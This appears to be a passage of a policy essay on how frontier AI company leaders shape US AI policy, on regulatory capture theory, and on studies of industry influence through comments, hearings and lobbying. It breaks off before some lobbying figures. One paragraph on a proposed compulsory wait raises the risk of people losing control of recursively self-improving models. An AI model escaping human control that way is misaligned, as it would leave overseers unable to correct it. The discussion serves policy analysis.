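# The influence of AI company leaders on government AI policy, and how far to trust insiders' judgements

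## Who the insiders are and what is in dispute

A small number of companies, known in the field as frontier AI companies, train the most capable general AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their leaders talk directly with presidents, ministers and legislators. Officials listen partly because these leaders see each new model before the public does, but they are wary because the leaders stand to gain or lose a great deal of money from government decisions. People disagree about whether company leaders shape government policy on AI and, through it, the direction the technology takes. They also disagree about how far outsiders should believe what the leaders and their staff say about AI's risks and what anyone should do.

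Both questions became pressing in the autumn of 2026, when the leaders disagreed in public. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI backed the direction, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia asked for no limits. They played down the fear of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products, according to CityNews' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). In Mediafax's *Șefii marilor companii de IA, în fața lui Trump*, Huang argues that a developer who cannot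 fix a safety problem should not release the product.

President Trump hears both camps. In late September he had a private dinner with Amodei, although he has rejected the safeguards Amodei wants, according to CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Two days later, at the White House lunch where the companies signed a voluntary safety accord, Huang sat on the president's right and Musk on his left. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, which carries reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes how Huang broke off a live interview earlier that month to take a call from Trump, who told the audience over the phone's speaker that AI would not take over the world. It also reports that White House officials hold regular calls with Altman and with executives at Anthropic, while Zuckerberg and Huang urge the president himself to keep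 a light touch, the approach that appeared to be winning in September.

Whether AI leaders have influence is a separate question from whether they should be trusted. If Trump takes Huang's advice, that is evidence of Huang's access, not of the models' safety. Likewise, the models don't become more or less dangerous if Congress ignores Amodei. An influential leader can be right, and people arguing about motives tend to forget that an honest one can be wrong. Vice President JD Vance said that companies begging for regulation felt to him like "a Trojan horse". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry at the public's expense because of the industry's influence. In VandeHei and Allen's account, Sacks argues that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a giant can absorb and a small firm cannot. He may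 well be right, but everything Amodei says about the danger could also be true.

The two questions are connected in one respect, because a leader who knows that officials will act on a warning has a reason to word it for effect.

### What the companies sell

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models and has no older business to fall back on. It went public in mid-November 2026, in what The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* calls the biggest initial offering in history, so Amodei's statements to Congress now also reach shareholders. He wants pacing written into law because, he argues, nothing else will bind every developer. The request alone does not show whether he is acting out of fear of the technology or because Anthropic plans to slow down anyway and wants its rivals to do the same.

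OpenAI makes ChatGPT and sells models to consumers and businesses. Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, founded the company with others. On 30 November the two proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Their tone had changed a good deal in a year. At a White House dinner in September 2025, Altman credited Trump's leadership for investment in the industry, and Brockman thanked the administration for its optimism (Crouse, *Trump Hosts Zuckerberg, Cook, More at White House Dinner*, 2025).

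Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose main income is advertising, so it can probably bear a delay more easily than Anthropic can. Hassabis co-founded the laboratory, now chairs it, and is also Alphabet's chief scientist. In the summer of 2026 he pitched White House officials on an industry-funded body that would set AI standards. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk told Trump they disliked the idea, in part because the body might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

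Meta also depends on advertising, which it sells on Facebook and Instagram, and it trains its own models. Zuckerberg's standing in Washington is recent. In August 2024, Trump wrote that Zuckerberg could spend the rest of his life in prison, according to R&D World's *7 of 13*. Eighteen months later, Zuckerberg had a seat on the president's science council.

Musk, who runs SpaceX and whose company xAI makes the Grok models, does not fit neatly with either the industry's worriers or its optimists. He has called for safety measures to catch up with the technology, but he helped to stall the standards body that Hassabis proposed.

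Nvidia sells the chips on which nearly everyone else trains and runs models, but it is not a frontier AI company itself. Huang therefore profits when all the laboratories build quickly, whichever of them wins, and a general slowdown would reduce his sales. Tighter export rules would too, and on these he and Amodei are directly opposed. Amodei has publicly backed three bills that would restrict the export of advanced technology, including Nvidia's chips. Huang's opinion about runaway AI fits his commercial interest, which is a reason to look for other evidence but does not refute it.

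### The officials

Sacks is the most important official for a newcomer to know about. He is a venture capitalist and a co-host of the technology podcast *All-In*. At the start of Trump's second term he became the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, an informal title for the person who coordinates policy on a subject. He served as a special government employee, and the Office of Government Ethics required his firm to sell some, but not all, of its AI holdings. The firm's portfolio includes stakes in SpaceX and many AI start-ups. Some administration officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation. In March 2026 he left the post to co-chair the science council. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes him as a powerful outside adviser with direct access to the president.

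He thinks safety is the developers' job and that the public alarm is turning into "a panic", as he put it in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), however, describes him as backing the idea of a slowdown, and quotes his advice that the leaders should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Given his other statements, the line looks more like a taunt than support for a slowdown. At most it means that companies may slow down if they like and that government should not make them.

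Jay Clayton became AI czar in October 2026 and heads a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force. (Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".) Clayton is also director of national intelligence. He was a Wall Street lawyer and then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and he has no background in the technology industry (The Korea Times, *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar*, 2026). He will have to take much of what he is told about AI on trust. Other people in the White House are in a similar position. Hindustan Times describes aides learning about AI as they go and quizzing people in the industry about how things work.

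Several senior officials want more scrutiny than Sacks does. They include Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who worries about AI-led attacks on the banks. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, often sides with them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, matters because he oversees a government unit that tests AI models.

AI company leaders have less support in Congress than their access to the White House might suggest. Lawmakers of both parties complained about them to Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*. John Curtis, a Republican senator from Utah, said it was hard to imagine a group more out of touch with ordinary Americans. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, said nobody can trust billionaires to make decisions that keep people safe.

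### Where the two sides meet

Company leaders and officials have seven main points of contact:

- Private calls and meals: Zuckerberg talks often with Trump and with Lutnick, according to 凤凰网's *黄仁勋等科技领袖私下游说Anthropic CEO 质疑AI警告过于极端* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal story.
- Advisory councils: Zuckerberg, Huang and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin are among the 13 first appointees to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in FedScoop's *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison for science, tech advisory panel*.
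- Hearings: legislators question a leader in public and on the record.
- Written comments: companies answer when an agency asks the public for views on a plan or a draft rule.
- Lobbying: companies pay their own staff or outside firms to press their case with legislators and officials.
- Donations: Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and Brockman and his wife have given $25 million in Trump's second term.
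- Staff who change sides: people move from the industry into government, as Sacks did, or from government into the industry.

Outsiders can see some of these contacts better than others. Hearings and written comments leave a public record, but phone calls don't. Most of what the public knows about the calls to Trump comes from unnamed people talking to reporters, and those people may have their own reasons for saying who persuaded whom. The calls still matter. Some officials have told AI executives that the White House struggles to build a consensus when the industry is divided and chief executives call the president directly.

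The channels also favour different companies. The council's first list included nobody from Anthropic or OpenAI, and Musk was missing too. Altman would therefore seem to have influence if we counted donations, but none if we counted council seats.

### Three kinds of judgement

Insiders here are people who work, or recently worked, at a frontier AI company. This definition excludes Huang and Sacks, however much they know. An insider assessment is an insider's stated judgement about what AI models can do, how likely they are to cause harm, or what AI strategy is wise. Speakers usually don't distinguish between these three kinds of judgement.

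Amodei, for example, proposes that the law should make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to build the next one. His proposal depends on three claims. The first, about capability, is that the new model can do a serious share of the work of building its successor, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second, about risk, is that people could lose control of this process if nobody has examined the model beforehand. The third, about strategy, is that the reduction in danger from a compulsory wait would outweigh its drawbacks, including whatever Chinese developers do in the meantime. A listener could accept the first claim, partly accept the second and reject the third without contradiction. Clayton seems to hold roughly this position. He calls the technology a national security issue, but he thinks a pause would be bad strategy because other countries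 will go on building.

Access to unreleased models helps insiders most in judging what the models can do, because they can give a model a task and see what happens. On 30 November, for instance, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Outsiders could not have known this beforehand. After the disclosure they could examine the attack, and experts noted that it needs an impractical amount of computing power. Outsiders can often check insiders' claims about capability later in this way. The insiders' head start is also short. Amodei himself says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

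Access also helps insiders judge how likely harm is, but less. They hear of accidents early. Anthropic's models were behind safety incidents that affected government websites, and Curi reports that Amodei attended the September gathering with Trump without disclosing them; the company told officials on 8 October. Anthropic says that it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. But the chance of serious harm depends on much that no laboratory can observe from within, such as who gets hold of a model, what they want to do with it, and how well a bank or a water utility defends itself. There are also no past cases of the worst outcomes to count. Zuckerberg and Amodei both run companies that train frontier models, and they have come to opposite conclusions. They see different models and have different interests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests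 that access alone does little to settle how likely harm is.

Insiders' access helps them least on strategy. Whether pacing is wise depends on how rivals, voters, Congress and the Chinese government would respond, which insiders can't learn from working with models. They have some of the relevant facts. Amodei knows, for example, what a six-week delay costs Anthropic, and he calls the cost "very substantial". Their record on politics is less impressive. Anthropic put forward an AI safety bill that included federal preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject, although the company has opposed preemption unless strict federal rules come with it. One of its senior policy staff then had to walk back parts of the bill. Commercial interest also influences judgements about strategy the most, because a strategy determines who must slow down and who pays.

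### Leaders, staff and former staff

An insider's role also matters. Leaders see the whole company, can act on their views by delaying a model, and have the most to gain or lose from what officials conclude. They also speak for the company to investors and regulators, so their public statements may differ from what they would say in private.

Current employees are often closer to the models than their chief executive is, though each sees only part of the work. They have salaries and usually shares to protect, and those who disagree with their employer tend to talk to reporters anonymously. In November 2026 VandeHei and Allen reported in Axios that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. They add that Amodei confirmed some of this, which is more confirmation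 than outsiders usually get. But they don't say how many employees held these views, and worried employees have more reason to call a journalist than contented ones.

Former employees can speak more freely, and some make real sacrifices to do so. The best-known case of 2026 is Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic and whose safety warnings caused an uproar in Washington in September. Even so, Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", as Hallas reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026), and the hosts of *All-In* spent much of their next episode on the same theme. A former employee may indeed have a cause or a grievance. More often, the problem is that their knowledge is out of date, since a researcher who left a year ago has not seen the models now being debated.

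## Theories of industry influence and the studies that catalogue its channels

Regulatory capture, the charge that Sacks makes against Amodei, comes from theories much older than the AI industry. These theories differ over how an industry gets its way, and so over what evidence an observer should expect to find if it has.

### Incumbents who ask for rules

The best-known theory of industry influence comes from the economist George Stigler. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that industries usually acquire the regulation they live under, and that it works mainly for their benefit. Firms lack the state's power to coerce, so a trucking company needs something like a licensing board to keep a competitor from opening for business. A cash subsidy would attract newcomers who would share it, so an industry with political strength will generally prefer a rule that limits entry.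 Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry.

Voters put up with this because each of them loses little and would have to spend time finding out about it. The industry stands to gain a lot, and it can offer political parties the votes and money they need.

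Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. If economic interests shaped these limits, they should have been looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were good enough to bear the weight. The limits followed this pattern, and the three factors together accounted for about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave weaker results, as Stigler admitted.

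Applied to AI, the theory predicts that established developers will ask for mandatory licences or expensive tests, that would-be competitors will object, and that fewer new developers will appear once the rules are in force. It does not quite predict that the largest firms will do best, because Stigler thought small firms had more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil quotas, for example, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest could import 3.8%.

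The worry about giants rests instead on compliance costs. A $5 million safety audit would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far better than small innovators can, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business. Peltzman argues that a rule with this effect may still be good for health or safety on balance. The audits that Sacks objects to could therefore be worth having even if they hurt small AI firms.

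### Officials who are swamped or impressed

Stigler's politicians get something in return for their help, but Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, described how industry can gain influence without such an exchange. When an American agency drafts a rule, the law requires it to consider everything outsiders send in, with no limit on the amount. Appeal courts, in comparison, cap the number of pages in a brief. A company with enough lawyers and engineers can therefore keep up a stream of studies, letters, meetings and petitions. Public interest groups run out of money to read it all, and some drop out. The agency is left with a file that comes mostly from one side, and it knows that side is the most likely to sue.

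Wagner called this information capture. It can happen even when officials are determined to resist it, or when companies are not trying to manipulate anyone. Because the officials may be entirely honest, the evidence to look for would be a one-sided regulatory record. She drew mainly on rules about pollution and toxic chemicals, which are highly technical and hard for the public to follow.

A phone call to the president produces no such file, and the problem there is more often too little information than too much. Other writers now use "information capture" more broadly, to mean the influence an industry gains because officials depend on technical facts it produces or controls. When an official must take such facts on trust, as Clayton must, a company can sway him by choosing which ones to show him, without telling him anything false.

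In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, the law professor James Kwak (2013) added a third route, cultural capture. Officials may adopt an industry's outlook because they identify with its people, move in the same circles, or look up to them. If he is right, officials can side with an industry much as they would under ordinary capture, even when nobody is corrupt and they expect no donation or future job.

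Kwak found cultural capture hard to distinguish from plain ideology, which is a serious problem for AI policy. Sacks's decisions would look the same whether he dislikes regulation because his fellow venture capitalists do or because he has thought about it and believes it does harm.

### Why capture can mean too much regulation or too little

A company gains from a rule that hurts its rivals more than itself, and loses from one that mostly raises its own costs or delays its products. An influential industry may therefore press for strict rules in some cases and for none in others. Public debate about AI has focused on companies pressing for strict rules, but scholars of regulation now count both as regulatory capture.

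*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as harm to the public interest caused by industry influence. This excludes cases where a company persuades officials to adopt a good policy, as well as bad policies that officials arrive at on their own.

The first condition is hard to apply to the dispute between Amodei and Huang, because judging who has captured whom requires knowing roughly how dangerous AI is. Suppose Congress enacts the compulsory wait that Amodei proposes. If the danger is slight, the wait may simply benefit the companies already in front, but if it is grave, the public needs the wait, whoever asked for it. If Congress instead does nothing, as Huang and Zuckerberg would like, the inaction would look like capture if the danger is grave and like good sense if it is slight. An accusation of capture therefore cannot refute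 a warning about risk, because anyone who makes it has already assumed that the warning is wrong.

### What would count as proof

The second condition, that influence produced the policy, is also hard to establish. Carpenter and Moss (2013) observed in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that generations of scholars had found regulators' decisions that matched an industry's wishes, but few had shown that this was capture. Officials may instead be representing their constituents, they may have sound reasons to give weight to some feature of the firms, or the industry and the public may want the same thing.

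One of the oldest documents in this literature is a letter from 1892, which Carpenter and Moss (2014) quote in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the end of the federal commission that supervised railways, because the commission would come to share the railways' point of view as it aged. The letter shows only what one lawyer with an interest in the matter expected, though scholars have cited it ever since as evidence that the commission did come to share that view.

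Their more recent example concerns cotton dust in textile mills. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the dust standard once they had complied with it, and he inferred that they valued it as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but American rules are hard to change in any case, and this one may have lasted through inertia or public support. Stigler's evidence on truck limits has a similar weakness, because it shows that the rules matched interests but not how anyone secured the rules.

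To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, a researcher would have to know what officials intended before a company approached them, what the company asked for, what changed afterwards, and whether that would have changed anyway. Political scientists call this step-by-step reconstruction process tracing. In Huang's case, it would mean finding out whether Trump would have rejected safeguards without the phone calls, since he may already have disliked regulation and been taking calls from people who agreed with him.

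### What policy experts told interviewers

The two main studies of AI companies' influence catalogue the channels it takes, one drawing on interviews and the other on news articles. Neither attempts such a reconstruction.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, and otherwise to academics, researchers and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. They contacted nobody then working at a company that develops general-purpose models. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer asked what AI regulation should achieve and which companies were trying to shape it, then showed the expert a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time. In its final form the table had 15 mechanisms. These are the ones for which the study gives a clear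 count:

| Mechanism | What companies do | Interviews, of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Frame the problem, and steer which risks and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Put their case to officials in meetings, hearings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote researchers whom officials may consult | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts, or select the flattering ones | 9 |
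| Status | Benefit from officials' regard for technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money to campaigns, or favours to officials | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Slow the work of agencies or standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Send officials more than they can assess | 1 |
| Private threats | Warn of lawsuits or bad publicity | 0 |

The experts' examples of agenda-setting included telling legislators that regulation would make America lose an arms race with China. They also counted it as agenda-setting when Anthropic publishes its own safety policy or several companies sign voluntary commitments at the White House, because legislators tend to start from those documents when they consider what a law should contain. Wei and colleagues add that this isn't always harmful. As an example of information management, the experts mentioned how little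 OpenAI had disclosed about GPT-4 compared with earlier models.

The experts' answers fit Kwak's ideas better than Stigler's or Wagner's. Only three interviews touched on Stigler's mechanism, in which companies use regulation against competitors, and most of the experts feared weak rules or none. One said barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model already cost a billion dollars. Another said AI developers had no reason to build such barriers yet because they had not managed to commercialise their products. Anthropic's record stock market offering shows that this is no longer true, so the low count for Stigler may be out of date. Wagner's mechanism, in which companies flood regulators with paper, came up once, probably because there were hardly any AI rules to comment on. In line with Kwak's ideas, one expert thought politicians wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO", although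 nobody suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry as financial regulators had with banks.

Several experts also described executives who opposed regulation by appealing to "the builders", engineers who supposedly understood AI too well to fear it. In 2026 some of the most prominent builders say they are afraid of it. Both sides now appeal to inside knowledge, so officials ought to be more careful about accepting that appeal from either.

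Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was captured. They described attempts to influence it, and interviews can establish only what people believe about those attempts. Fifteen mentions of agenda-setting show that the experts were thinking about it, but not that it changed a law. Seeing a list may also have prompted them to name items they would not have thought of. The researchers chose the experts partly by referral, so some may have known one another and shared the same stories. Still, congressional staffers have sat in meetings that outsiders cannot observe, and there may be few better witnesses to private persuasion.

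### What the news reports

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of industry influence, drawn partly from the history of the tobacco, oil and drug industries, and looked for them in 100 news articles.

Twenty-five of the articles came from a pool that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories. To find them, the team searched Google News for coverage of AI policy around the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France between late 2023 and early 2025, and around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The search gave 24,629 results, of which 683 were Reuters stories with certain words in their headlines. The team then picked out 181 that looked relevant and sampled 75 of those.

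Two people read each article separately and noted any mechanisms they saw. Their choices matched exactly on 21 of the 100 articles, partly overlapped on 44, and did not overlap on 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they could not agree on. That left 249 instances, with at least one in all but 11 articles. Because the final labels depended on these discussions, a different team might well have settled on different ones.

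The two most frequent categories were attempts to shape public debate and "elusion of law". Companies disregarded existing laws in 17% of the articles and interpreted them in self-serving ways in 14%, mostly over copyright, privacy, competition and labour. About half of the articles also contained an argument used to justify the industry's conduct, most commonly that regulation stifles innovation.

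Lawbreaking is an odd thing to rank so high on a list of ways to capture regulators, because a company can train a model on pirated books without persuading anyone to change the rules. Birhane and colleagues argue that violations without consequences become normal and weaken the agencies that should punish them. That concern is fair, but under Wei and colleagues' definition, unpunished violations are capture only if the industry also influenced the enforcers.

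Carpenter and Moss's objection applies directly to another item on the list, "government adopting industry framing", which covers officials who repeat the industry's position while dismissing others. A news story seldom gives a coder enough information to tell whether such an official was captured or weighed the arguments and agreed.

The choice of articles matters a great deal as well. Coders found lobbying in 40% of the articles from the researchers' forum and in 3% of the Reuters stories. It would be a mistake to conclude from the second figure that AI companies rarely lobby, when 13 of the 17 interviews two years earlier had brought up advocacy. Reuters reports lawsuits and fines because they happen in public, and private meetings mostly don't. The headline filter may have added to the imbalance, since its list of words included "antitrust" but not "lobbying". (It also included OpenAI,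 Google and Meta, but not Anthropic.)

Birhane and colleagues call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but they acknowledge that their study does not measure how much capture there is or whether any mechanism affected a regulation. Their judgement that capture is an emergency does not come from the data, and the counts alone would not persuade someone who did not already share it.

### Whether government can do without the industry

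Both studies treat the industry's presence in policymaking mainly as a hazard, but officials also need what the companies know. Three advocates argued over this in April 2026 in *Debatable*, an exchange that Chalfant (2026) edited for the news site Semafor.

Jeff Hauser, who runs a watchdog group called the Revolving Door Project, wanted governments to regulate AI companies without letting them write the rules. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thought the greater problem was officials' ignorance. He argued that governments are so far behind that they often don't know what to ask, while companies know which abilities are emerging in their models and how well the tests for them work. Rules that ignored this knowledge, he said, would fail or do harm. Nathan Leamer called it a "dangerous fantasy" to regulate AI while keeping its builders at a distance.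 He has a stake in the answer because he leads Build American AI, which is affiliated with Leading the Future, a political fund that backs pro-AI candidates.

Hauser, Leamer and Chilukuri disagree less than it seems. Hauser accepts that government should collect as much information from companies as it can, and Leamer accepts that academics, officials and voters should have a part in setting safety standards. They still disagree about who should do the drafting, and how far officials can use the industry's facts without adopting its preferences. Chilukuri's answer is the most useful of the three, because he wants government to narrow the gap in expertise and concedes that this will take time. He also blames campaign finance and the movement of staff between government and industry for destroying the trust that cooperation needs.

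A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a cryptocurrency exchange that had sent Congress a group of former senior officials who used to work on preventing cybercrime. The former officials knew their subject, and they mixed helpful information with points that suited the company. A legislator could hardly separate the two without an equally knowledgeable adviser who didn't work for the company. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend paying for expertise inside government and for research that does not depend on industry money.

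Wagner suggested a cheaper remedy: set the dominant companies against one another so that each has a reason to expose what the others leave out. The 2026 quarrel among AI leaders already does some of this. An expert in the 2024 interviews called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", but on pacing there is no consensus for officials to defer to. They can ask Amodei and Huang to respond to each other's claims, though they will learn less this way about anything all the companies prefer to keep private.

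## What public records show about comments, testimony, meetings and money

The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed, and the reporters whose stories Birhane and colleagues coded, could describe only the influence they had noticed. Researchers can also go through public records systematically and count what they find. American agencies post the comments that outsiders send them, the Senate publishes its hearings, and lobbyists and political committees have to file accounts. However, these records cover only the contacts that the law makes public.

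### Comments to federal agencies

If information capture is happening, it should leave traces in the comments that agencies receive on AI rules. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for those traces. They searched the Federal Register, the government's journal of proposed rules and notices, and selected 40 dockets from 10 agencies. A docket is the public file on one proposed rule or request for views, and each of these dealt mainly with AI and had led to some published response. The dockets had drawn 13,698 comments. The team removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from private individuals, then removed mass mailings and unreadable files, which left 2,664.

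A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then extracted every citation along with the sentence it supported. To check the results, the team marked up 101 comments by hand. The model found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on the type, and about four-fifths of what it returned was correct. The full set contained 26,540 citations, more than half of them to websites and a fifth to research articles.

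Businesses sent 709 comments, more than any other group, but for comments of equal length they cited fewer sources than every group except private individuals. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society organisations 2.3 times, government bodies 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations cited laws more than three times as often as businesses. Tran and colleagues suspect a division of labour in which firms write loosely sourced letters and their associations make the legal arguments.

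They also found that businesses did not cite their own work more than other commenters did. They had expected businesses to do so because food companies had in public health consultations. More than half of the commenters they examined cited themselves at least once, but 38 commenters made 54.8% of all 3,817 self-citations. These 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was preprints (papers posted before peer review), compared with 38.5% for universities.

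All this is evidence against the idea that companies win by submitting more studies than anyone else, but it is weaker evidence than Tran and colleagues suggest. Wagner's complaint was about volume, which a comparison at equal length can't measure. A company that sends 60 pages where a charity sends six may still overwhelm the agency. Tran's team also discarded every attachment after the first, and the discarded ones often contained research papers and reports. A company's most valuable information, such as how an unreleased model behaved in testing, has no publication to cite. "Business" here includes every sort of firm, so the ratios aren't specific to frontier AI companies.

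We can't infer anything about private contact from the study. An executive who can call a cabinet secretary has little need to cite sources in a public comment. We would expect thinly sourced comments if companies did their real persuading elsewhere, but also if they did very little persuading.

Comments may influence rules less than their place in the official record suggests. Tran and colleagues report a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When an agency cited a comment, the binding text of the rule stayed the same about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited well-resourced groups and then rejected what they wanted. Love's explanation is that agencies were preparing for lawsuits while keeping their freedom to decide. Still, the text changed in about a third of cases, which is a fair number, and earlier research by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues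 found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules.

### Did the companies write the AI Action Plan?

The 2025 AI Action Plan offers the best chance to compare what AI companies asked for with what they got. The White House invited views on the plan, a statement of the administration's priorities, in February and published it in July. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), by the think tank IFP, reports that 93% of the 10,068 submissions came from individuals, about 95% of whom wrote about copyright. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, compared the plan with the submissions from organisations and found that the plan doesn't mention copyright. The plan also leaves out a national privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses, which many organisations had requested.

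The companies got more of what they asked for. Dinesh compared the plan with seven companies' submissions in *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student paper from Georgetown University. Amazon and Google wanted federal preemption of state AI laws, and OpenAI wanted it for rules on the security of frontier models. Under the plan, agencies were to limit funds for states with burdensome AI rules. Amazon and Anthropic asked for federal help in testing models for national security risks, which the plan promised. OpenAI asked for data centres to be exempt from certain environmental reviews. Meta wanted support for open models, which anyone can download and modify, and a nationwide permit for data centres under the Clean Water Act. The plan took up all three ideas.

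Dinesh argues that this can't be coincidence, because the law requires agencies to consider the comments they receive. But that duty applies when an agency makes a binding rule, and the Action Plan is advisory. A better test is to ask, for each match, who else wanted the same thing and what officials already thought.

Several of the matches then look weaker. Meta may have been the only large company to press for open models, as Dinesh says, but IFP counted 156 recommendations from organisations on open-source AI, many of them to fund it. Wider use of environmental exemptions was also a common theme among more than 1,100 recommendations on infrastructure, so OpenAI was far from alone in asking for it.

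The administration had also made its general direction clear before the comments arrived. Trump had signed an order in January promising to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, and Vance had warned against "hand-wringing about safety". The companies seem to have listened. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* counts one use of the word "safety" in each of the long submissions from OpenAI and Google, and none in Meta's. Anthropic used it only in the name of the government's AI Safety Institute, and presented testing powerful models as a matter of national security. Some of the resemblance between the submissions and the plan therefore arose because the companies wrote what they thought the White House wanted to read.

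The Clean Water Act permit is harder to explain without company influence, because Meta had named it and officials who want faster construction don't automatically think of that particular permit. My best reading of such a case is that the White House chose the goal and a company supplied the means, but only drafts of the plan or testimony from the people who wrote it could confirm this.

Google, OpenAI and Meta all wanted looser export controls on advanced chips, or exemptions from them, but the plan called for stricter enforcement. Dinesh treats this as the limit of industry influence. It may also reflect a split within the industry, since Amodei has backed tighter controls, and Meyer (2025) noted at the time that the companies had very different ideas about how to thwart China. Most of the 194 recommendations on export controls in IFP's database also favoured strengthening them or making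 them work better.

### Who testified in the Senate

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied the roughly 15 hours of testimony from the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024.

Industry was the largest group of witnesses, but Leach goes too far in describing the participants as "overwhelmingly" from the technology industry. Leach counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, while the paper's list has 21 witnesses. Eight of them are labelled only as industry, three combine industry with academic or research work, and two used to work in the industry. The other eight came from universities, the media and state government. Only Altman and Amodei led frontier AI companies. One of the witnesses with a mixed label, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had signed a public letter in 2023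 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, so he was not mainly there to speak for business. Former staff of OpenAI and Google testified at the last hearing.

Leach sorted the testimony into themes and found three beliefs that industry witnesses voiced and senators shared: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must build it to protect American values. In the first hearing, for instance, Altman said AI might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems could not. In the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat.

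That looks like a senator absorbing a company's message, but other examples don't fit. Leach pairs a remark by William Dally of Nvidia, that the AI genie was out of the bottle, with a similar one by Senator Cory Booker. Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker did not get the phrase from Dally's testimony. Senator Chris Coons also brought up Chinese values at the first hearing, well before some of the industry statements that Leach quotes on the subject. The senators may have picked up these ideas from newspapers or from earlier meetings with companies, or may already have held them. The transcripts show that senators and executives said similar things, which is roughly what Carpenter and Moss warned scholars not to mistake for capture.

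### Meetings and lobbying reports

European and British records show more about private contact. The European Commission publishes the meetings that its commissioners and senior officials hold with lobbyists, and British departments publish ministers' meetings with outside organisations. An entry usually gives the date, the organisation and a few words about the subject. These registers show that a company met a minister, and how often companies got meetings compared with charities or unions, but not what anyone asked for or promised.

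The United States has no equivalent. No federal law requires the president to publish a list of the executives he meets or speaks to by phone. Lobbyists file quarterly reports with Congress, which list the money spent, the bills and issues concerned, and the chamber or agency contacted, but not the official's name or the date of the conversation.

Dinesh took the following figures from OpenSecrets, a research group that compiles these reports. The figures cover spending from 2020 to August 2025, so they don't include spending during the disputes of 2026.

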